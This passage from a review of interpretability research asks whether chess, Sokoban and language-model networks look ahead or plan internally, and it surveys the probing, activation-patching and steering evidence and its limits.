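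A rule like "don't put a knight where a pawn can take it" would rule out the first move. The rook move isn't mate in the current position, because the pawn on h7 is in the way. The sacrifice works only because of what White can do after the capture.

### Choosing puzzles and altering them

Many chess puzzles need little look-ahead because a familiar pattern reveals the answer. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to filter out such puzzles. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have one winning first move and a best line of at least three moves. They dropped every puzzle in which the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, because they could only search its activations for the right line if the network was likely to follow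 it. Finally, they required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

Look-ahead is most likely to show up in these positions, so the results don't measure how much the network uses it in ordinary games. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

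Activation patching required a second position for each puzzle, with a small but decisive difference. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the small network's score for it, then chose the one that altered the small network's output least. In the knight sacrifice, the changed square is h6. A piece there would block the rook's check, so White would lose the knight for nothing.

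### Patching one square at a time

The researchers then patched activations from the altered position into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the winning move,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. In the knight sacrifice, patching h6 did the most damage in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer and g6 in a late one. Information about whether the rook's path is clear therefore seems to pass through the square of the third move before it reaches the square of the first.

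The other puzzles showed the same order on average. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 or so squares with no special role, and these averaged only 0.55.

The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers aren't sure why, but one possibility they suggest is that hiding the reply wouldn't make the first move look worse. Moving the knight to g6 would look even better if the network didn't account for Black being able to take it.

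### From the third move back to the first

When the researchers patched whole attention heads, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares that information can move between. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. The researchers set only this entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

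The researchers also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of one kind of piece (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). If the network works out what a rook on h4 would attack, it might use the rook heads to do so, even though no rook is on h4 yet. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked all information leaving that move's square through them, except to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference. The test used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, which excludes the knight sacrifice.

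Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. Given the square t₁ where the first move lands, it estimates the probability that the third move lands on square y:

P(y) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h stands for a square's activations, and U, V and c are learned. The formula is modeled on how an attention head computes how strongly one square attends to another. Applied after layer 12, the probe identified the right square in 92% of puzzles held out from its training. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time, so the accuracy doesn't come from the probe alone.

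### How far the evidence goes

All these effects are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 did less damage than zeroing the rest of the head. The clearest evidence therefore comes from puzzles with sacrifices. Erik Jenner said in the AXRP podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that some puzzles showed no effect. He said the team could explain each one it checked, but accepted that this might not convince readers.

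Jenner and colleagues don't have a full account of the network's algorithm. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might take each possible first move and examine what could follow. They claim look-ahead but not search because they tested only one line per puzzle. A network could look ahead without searching by examining a single promising line and falling back on a safe-looking move if that line fails.

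Jenner told Filan about an informal test of whether the network considers several lines. The researchers used a few positions in which two different first moves led to mate. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but collapsed when they interfered with both. A network that takes the best of several lines would behave this way, but the researchers never extended the test to a large set of puzzles.

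### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) uses the same network to study later moves and alternative lines. The results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz describes each type by numbering the squares where the moves land. The knight sacrifice has the pattern 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4.

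In longer puzzles, the fifth move's square also affected the choice of first move, but by how much depended on the preceding moves:

| What happens just before and at the later move | Example | Effect of patching the later move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | strong |
| The last three moves land on three different squares | 11234 | moderate |
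| The opponent moves somewhere, and the player captures there | 11233 | weak |

The third move showed the same order. The seventh move followed that order only loosely, and its square had a small effect. A probe could identify that square only slightly better in the trained network than in a random one. The abstract's claim that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" counts both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. It seems to be close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

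L12H12 is involved at each of these distances. In 11223 puzzles, for example, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in mate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in the others. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply isn't a capture on the first move's square, no single head matters much. A probe can also decode the opponent's replies from the activations, although patching the squares of those replies has little effect.

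To test alternative lines, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for ones in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move also needed a clear reply and a clear follow-up, and the player's four moves, two in each line, had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles qualified, and the published results cover four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other.

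We should expect part of this effect simply because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and the other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 before the network turns scores into probabilities, A rises to 63% even though A's own score hasn't changed. The result still suggests that the score of each first move depends on its own follow-up. In puzzles where both lines begin with a sacrifice, L12H12 also seems to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, with little mixing between the lines. Together with the final comparison of scores, this looks much like a search over two lines.

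### Separate pathways for separate moves

Lin and colleagues followed the computation through a whole network instead of starting from particular squares. They studied BT4, which is newer and stronger than the Leela network in the patching experiments. They trained simpler modules to imitate each of its layers using *sparse features*. In each module, only 30 features are active on a square at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing knight is here" or "our bishop controls this square". The modules' errors are up to 30% of the size of the original outputs.

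To trace a move, they removed each active feature in turn and kept those whose removal changed the move's probability most. They then linked two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one. The result is a pathway from the board to the move. For BT4's two favourite moves in a position, they compared the 100 most influential features of each pathway. Their measure of overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets together:

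| Positions | Overlap | Approximate number shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| BT4 strongly prefers one move | 1.63% | 3 |
| BT4 is nearly undecided | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves are by the same piece | 13.7% | 24 |

Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average and those in the other pathway by 1.8%. The network therefore evaluates its candidate moves largely in parallel.

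However, a network can evaluate moves in parallel without looking ahead. A network that used a different set of heuristics to score each move would also have separate pathways. The design of Leela's output makes this separation more likely, because it scores each move from the two squares where the move starts and ends.

One of the traced examples comes closer to look-ahead. When Lin and colleagues gave BT4 the knight sacrifice, the pathway for the first move included features for rook attacks on h4, and later features carried this information back to g6. The pathway also included the h7 pawn's control of g6. So a different method found a connection between the same two squares, h4 and g6, in a second Leela network.

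### Could it be a stored pattern?

A network could learn all this by memorizing tactics together with their follow-ups. For example, Leela might have learned to raise the score of a knight move to g6 and mark h4 as the next destination whenever the knight gives check, the h7 pawn has to take it, a rook can reach h4 and the queen covers g8. This rule never computes the position after the capture, so the mark on h4 would be a cached prediction.

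The rule would meet the first two requirements for runtime search, that the network represents future states and that its answer depends on them, at least if a future move can stand for the state it leads to. A probe could read the mark. Patching h4 would spoil the answer because h4 holds part of the evidence the rule uses, and a head like L12H12 would have to bring that evidence to g6. So the patching results, the single attention entry and the 92% accuracy aren't evidence against a stored pattern, however large the effects are. The comparison with the random network shows that training put the information there, but not that the network works it out afresh for each position.

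BT4 contains patterns of roughly this kind. One of its features marks squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. This feature describes a future event, but the network could compute it from the geometry of the current board.

The altered positions rule out crude pattern matching as an explanation. A rule for the knight sacrifice has to include the condition that h6 is empty, a condition that has little effect on the small network. But the researchers selected alterations that affected Leela, so its sensitivity to them isn't independent evidence that it looks ahead. A rule with more conditions would respond to them in the same way.

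The third requirement is that the network applies a transition model, and this is where look-ahead should differ from a stored pattern. The best evidence for it comes from the piece-movement heads. They seem to apply the general rules for a piece to a square that the piece hasn't reached, and blocking a head matters only for the kind of piece it handles. We'd expect this if the network works out the consequences of the third move. But a stored rule could use the same heads to check whether the line from h4 to the king is open, so the test makes the stored-pattern explanation less likely without ruling it out. The network also doesn't have to learn from scratch how squares are connected, because its input lists which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move.

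The results for later moves also weaken the objection, because the same head, L12H12, serves the third, fifth and seventh moves. We wouldn't expect that if Leela had memorized a separate pattern for each length of line. But L12H12 mostly delivers information about later moves to the first move's square, and this doesn't show how the network obtained that information. A collection of tactical patterns might also produce the differences between mates and other puzzles, and between captures and quiet replies. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

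The fourth requirement is that the network compares alternatives. Every policy network does this when it scores moves, and the experiments with two lines suggest that Leela's scores reflect what follows each move. But a network that had stored a pattern for each line would give the same result, so comparison is evidence of search only if the network has computed the lines it compares.

A mistake by BT4 suggests that stored evaluations can outweigh even a short line of play. Lin and colleagues found a position in which White can give mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would not miss it. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that has no part in the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. BT4 does solve nearly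 all mates in one. The attention head L12H12 can also attend to the winning line in puzzles where Leela chooses another move, so look-ahead may occur without determining the move.

The published probes read where future moves land, but not what the board looks like after them. A sharper test would check whether the network also represents these intermediate positions. In the knight sacrifice, the rook gives mate only after the pawn has left h7. If Leela computes this, its activations should represent h7 as empty after the second move, although a pawn is there now. Changing those activations to represent the pawn as still on h7 should then lower Leela's score for the knight move.

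Researchers could also replace the planned third move with another and see whether the first move changes to suit it. If the new follow-up is unfamiliar, a network that works back from it could find a matching first move, but a stored pattern would not include one. Jenner told Filan that his team had no such result. Subtracting the probe's direction often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes to the activations.

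## How does a network trained on Sokoban form its plans?

When researchers edited the plans of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, the network changed its other moves to fit the edits. They have also traced much of the computation that builds those plans.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a long straight wall can only slide along it. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. A rule like "push the nearest box to the nearest target" therefore fails on many levels, and it helps to work out the routes before pushing any boxes. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area inside the outer walls.

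### A network that repeats its computation

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban by *model-free reinforcement learning*. The network learned by trial and error from rewards for placing boxes and solving levels, without being given a transition model or a search procedure. "Model-free" describes only the training, because the network could still learn a transition model itself.

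The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. The most studied version has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. A layer updates these numbers with *kernels*, small grids of weights that combine the values at a square with those at its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs its three layers in order three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass through all three layers is a *tick*. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

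Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time. Their DRC network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. That alone is weak evidence of planning, since a network with no memory between moves solved 96%.

Results from smaller training sets are better evidence about whether the network memorizes levels. After training on only 10,000 levels, the DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. If the networks were memorizing levels, the larger one could memorize more and should have the wider gap. But a good set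 of heuristics would also carry over to new levels, so these results don't show that the network searches.

Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the DRC could keep computing on an unchanged board. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A recurrent network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board didn't improve. Extra time wouldn't improve a lookup table's answers, so the DRC's answer must develop over repeated steps. Search would explain this, but so would heuristics that need several rounds of computation to carry information across the board.

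In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked at levels that their own DRC solved only when it waited for six extra steps. Without the wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which suggests that a greedy push spoiled the rest of the level. The benefit of waiting didn't correlate with the number of positions that A* examines on the same level, so if the network searches, it probably doesn't search the way A* does.

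### Reading the plan square by square

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in a DRC's activations using two kinds of probe. For each square, one kind was trained to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the other to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square, so it had just 160 weights.

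For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that gives the five possible answers equal weight. The probes did far better on this score than similar probes that read the board itself. Letting a probe also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the score, so each part of the plan seems to be stored at the square it concerns.

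When the probes' answers are drawn on the board as arrows, they form routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change as the network computes. In one level the researchers designed, the network's first plan was to push a box down a short corridor towards a target. This would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the player no way to get behind it and push. A few ticks later, the network had switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the network changed which box it would push to which target.

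These are chosen examples, but the plans also improved on average. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes became able to make these predictions. These results are consistent with the network building and correcting plans, but a slow heuristic that overrides a fast one could also turn a bad plan into a good one.

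### Editing the plan

To find out whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and another 25 with a short and a long route for a box to reach its target. Rotations and reflections brought each set to 200. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers tried to steer it onto the long one by adding the probe's direction for "never" on squares along the short route, and the direction for one arrow at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

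| Layer edited | Player's route | Same, random direction | Box's route | Same, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied widely, so the comparison is weakest for box routes in layer 1. The other results are clear, and they are more informative than a patch that only spoils an answer, because the edits supplied a single arrow of the longer route and the network filled in the rest. If the network had retrieved one finished plan for each level, we would expect the edits to break that plan rather than produce another that works.

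Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, on standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. They tried to change the direction of individual pushes and succeeded 49.3% of the time. Many of the new directions would have ruined the level, and the network tended not to follow those. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. The rate for the player's own steps was only 20.7%, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box moves. If the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it.

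### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

In the same network, a probe for box moves correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The probe gives the next direction for each square but not when the move will happen, and the 50 steps include the player's walks between boxes, so this result doesn't mean that the network simulates 50 moves in order.

The network also sometimes walks in a circle, returning to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most starting within the first five steps. They suspected that the cycles gave the network more time to compute. On hard levels, its plans were less accurate at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other games (a score of 51% against 68%), and then improved about 60% faster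 per step.

Two experiments support this explanation. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than a move in some versions. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the network did so, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly the same. A few cycles may be accidents, but most seem to serve as waiting time.

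### How a path grows

A probe can show where the plan is but not how the network makes it, which *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces in the network's weights. Of the network's 96 channels, the researchers found 59 that record future movement. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing an equal number (37) of the movement channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3%.

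The plan develops in several stages, although they overlap in time:

1. Kernels that read the board mark the first squares of possible paths, beside the boxes and the targets.
2. Other kernels extend these paths. A forward kernel in the "right" channel copies a value one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Weaker kernels carry a path around corners by passing values between channels.
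3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The same kernels carry negative values back along a path that leads nowhere, and this weakens it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until one is left.

The network then turns the box's path into steps for the player. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so a kernel copies each "down" mark into a channel for the player's moves, shifted one square up.

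The network stores later moves in long-term channels. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second direction until the first box has passed. Only the short-term channels compete, so the second direction isn't lost.

### Two routes around a wall

A small level shows how these parts work together. B is a box, T is its target and # is a wall. The dots are free squares that the player needs in order to get behind the box.

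```
.  .  .  .
.  B  a  b
.  c  #  d
.  e  f  T
```

The box can go right through a and b and then down through d, or down through c and e and then right through f. Both routes take four pushes. In a simplified version of the network, the marks spread like this:

| | "Right" channel | "Down" channel |
|---|---|---|
| First marks | B, f | B, d |
| After one extension | B, a, e, f | B, c, b, d |

Squares d and f are marked because a push from either square would put the box on the target. After one extension, the paths growing from the box have met those growing from the target, both routes are complete, and only B has two directions.

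Suppose "down" has a value of 0.52 on B and "right" has 0.50, and that at each update a direction's new value is twice its own value minus the other's, kept between 0 and 1. The values then change as follows:

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Because of a tiny difference, the player pushes the box down. The numbers in this example are made up, but the real network behaved similarly in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

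Now suppose that f is a wall. The path that goes down from B turns right at e and runs into the wall. The wall puts a negative value in the "right" channel at f, and the kernels carry its effect back through e and c to B. If this lowers "down" on B from 0.52 to 0.40, the network chooses "right" instead.

The researchers saw this kind of backtracking in a larger level, where a path growing backwards from the target took a wrong turn and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to the fork, the first direction weakened, and the path grew along the other branch. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

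This mechanism also explains why waiting helps. A path grows only a few squares per tick, so a long route may not be complete when the network has to make its first move.

### Larger boards

The DRC's last stage accepts only boards of the size used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the channels, so the rest of the network could run on boards of any size. Without retraining, it solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions, so the method extends to larger boards, though not reliably. It solved 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that were no larger than the training boards.

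In long zig-zag corridors, the network solved every level up to 15 × 15 squares and none from 16 × 16 upwards, however much extra time it had, so a lack of time can't be the reason it failed. Later work on its kernels suggests that very long paths fade before they are complete. Multiplying the strength of the relevant kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 × 25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. This would be hard to explain if the network were recognising familiar levels. The researchers found the same kinds of extension kernels, and the same competition between directions, in four other networks they trained separately.

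### A checklist for AI researchers

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) uses the findings of Bush and colleagues to test AI systems that do research. It divides the findings into 11 items: four about what probes can read, four about how plans develop and three about edits. Six language-model agents, working together in an environment called Station, were given a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. They had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' paper. An item counted as recovered if the agents' final report stated a similar finding and gave evidence for it.

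Over three runs, the agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 items on average. They did best on probes and less well on edits and on how plans develop. They missed the finding that paths grow from both ends. Two other research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the items.

The 2025 paper may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models. But recall alone probably doesn't explain the agents' results, since the other systems used the same models and did much worse. The scores also depend on agreement with the original findings, so they can't be used to check whether Bush and colleagues interpreted their results correctly. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers.

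### Is a spreading path a search?

Of the networks examined so far, this one comes closest to meeting all four requirements for runtime search:

| Requirement | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Future states represented | The channels give the next direction of a box on each square | No picture of the whole future board |
| Answer depends on them | Edits make the network follow a different route | Edits to single pushes often fail on hard levels |
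| Transition model applied | Kernels move a path one square per push and stop it at walls | Only part of the game's rules |
| Alternatives compared | Two routes coexist until one suppresses the other | The comparison takes place on single squares |

The evidence for the third requirement is much stronger than in chess. A kernel that moves a value one square to the right applies the effect of a push to the right, and it does this on every square of every level. This lets the network compute where a box would go on a board it has never seen.

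However, the player can push a box only by getting behind it. In the corridor that Bush and colleagues describe, the network gave up a path with no walls in the way because the player would have been stuck on the wrong side. Negative values at walls can't explain this. It's also unclear how the network assigns four boxes to four targets and decides which to push first. The researchers couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

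In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search, by a definition much like that of runtime search. They had found neither two plans present at the same time nor any record of a plan's value. The later example with two routes does show two plans at once.

The second is still in dispute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* treats the strength of a path as a kind of value, because targets raise it and dead ends lower it. But the strength doesn't reflect the length of the route, even though each step reduces the reward in training. The network usually chooses the shorter route, but only because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

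The paper also claims that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of that term requires an explicit objective, and marks that spread from the targets are at best a partial record of the training objective. The evidence that the network searches is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is a mesa-optimizer.

The network's paths spread while the boxes stand still, so they represent pushes that haven't happened, and the network discards some of them before it moves. One could also object that nothing here resembles a search tree, but this still distinguishes the network from water poured into a maze, which nobody would say plans. The water also finds the exit by spreading from each point to the next, but it has to go down the wrong passages to find the right one.

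A tree of whole positions would be impractical for a network this small. Four boxes can be placed on an empty 8 × 8 board in 635,376 ways, and including the player gives about 38 million positions. The 59 movement channels hold only 3,776 numbers for the same area. The DRC searches over squares for each box's route. Like the transformers that enlarge every node's set of reachable nodes at once, it doesn't list its options one by one. It's reasonable to call this search, as long as we don't mean that the network compares complete solutions to the level.

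## Do language models plan words they have not yet written?

The Sokoban network's plans are marks on squares that the boxes haven't reached. A word that a language model will write later can leave similar traces in its activations. In 2023, Pal and colleagues used probes and related tools to predict such words from a model's activations before the model wrote them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning, and give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, even though the task requires no planning.

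### Three reasons a later word can show up early

Information that helps a model choose the next word may also happen to help with a later one. For example, a model writing about a trial represents the topic because this helps it choose the next word, and a probe can use that representation to predict that "judge" will soon appear. Wu and colleagues (2024) call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*

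Alternatively, the model may compute something now because it will be useful for later predictions, which is called *pre-caching*. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) uses a toy task that requires pre-caching. The text starts with random letters, such as A C D A C B A D, and then repeats the letter that most often followed A, here C. To solve the task, a two-layer transformer has to record at each position whether the previous letter was A. That record doesn't help it predict the next random letter, but it does help it predict the repeated letter later.

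The later word may also act as a goal that shapes the words before it. For example, if a model is going to write "accountant", it should first write "an" and not "a".

Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching with *myopic training*. In ordinary training, an error on a later word also changes how the model processes the earlier words it drew on. Myopic training blocks those changes, so it doesn't reward the model for preparing anything at one position for use at another. If this makes the model much worse, a model trained the ordinary way must depend on pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues' myopic networks, for example, never learned the solution to the toy task. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching than in a synthetic task that requires it, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

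These results don't show whether later words shape earlier ones. Representing "accountant" helps a model predict the next word, "an", so even a myopic model could learn that representation.

Information can also be present before it's needed because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions will tend to run at others too. Rofin and colleagues traced how training produced an Othello network's internal representation of the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the 95% confidence interval for the estimated influence of shared weights was 2.9 to 9.9, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching (learning to compute information for use at later positions). So even information that only matters later may not have been computed in preparation.

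### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a useful test because the last word has to rhyme and make sense. A model can choose this word when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it earlier and write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported signs of planning in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activations down into sparse features, much as Lin and colleagues later did for a chess network. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example, in which Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.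 When they injected features for "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it didn't rhyme.

The change in the middle of the line is the best evidence of planning. The words "like a" set up a comparison with an animal, and they disappeared along with the word "rabbit". The planned word had therefore influenced the words leading up to it.

According to Jacopin's summary in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), the injected word appeared in the new line in 70% of cases in a sample of 25 poems, and the same intervention had no effect anywhere other than the line break. The Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either Haiku didn't plan or their tools missed the plan. Maar and colleagues add that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model isn't public.

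### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a word as planned only if an internal representation of it causes the model both to write the word later (*forward planning*) and to write something before it that prepares for it (*backward planning*). For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

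Their simplest test of both conditions uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the answer develops in three steps:

1. At the word "is", features for "accountant" become active.
2. These activate other features that promote "an".
3. The model writes "an", and can then write "accountant".

Most nouns take "a", so a model can get most of these prompts right by always writing "a", and only the prompts that need "an" are informative. The two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two improved with size, and the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The smaller models made this kind of mistake even when they knew the later word. In a similar task with numbers, they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

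Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the middle-sized models. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

Most of the "accountant" features' effect on "an" must pass through the intermediate step, rather than arising directly because the two words so often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. They also found the same kind of planning in "there is 1 dog left", where it is less plausible that the model treats the words as a single expression, as it might with "an accountant".

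This resembles tracing back one step from the target in a star graph. The model doesn't have to consider a second noun.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when the same models completed 985 rhyming couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but the models seemed to start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features marking the approaching line ending became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line. Information about the rhyme then moved into the second line.

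At the end of the first line, the researchers next suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the models had also chosen earlier words in the second line to lead up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the new second line and had the steered model complete each. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line, though it should have been more likely to after the new line if those words had led up to the rhyme. The models therefore planned the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but showed little sign of choosing the words before it to fit (backward planning).

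The larger models showed some planning a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". This happened in only a small minority of couplets.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues used a different test on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. To count as planning, a feature must promote a particular later word. Suppressing the feature must also change the next word, change at least one word between that and the later word, and remove the later word. Haiku's "rabbit" features would pass, because suppressing them where Haiku writes "like" changes that word and what follows, and "rabbit" no longer appears.

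Gemma completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features passed. The features promoting "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. Some responded to the word's sounds and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python because Python counts from 0. A feature for this "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. However, any change that closed the bracket early would also have removed the "1". The evidence would be stronger if injecting a different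 number led the model to write a program that used it properly, as with "green".

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about small models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe planning of this kind as universal. They used a simpler steering method. They took the average difference in a model's activations between first lines that rhyme with, for example, "light" and first lines that rhyme with "sing", multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single position. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. For example, Gemma 2 9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

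| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Conclusion about couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words | Plans the rhyme and writes towards it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion parameters | Average activations for a rhyme sound | Plans, even at 1 billion parameters |
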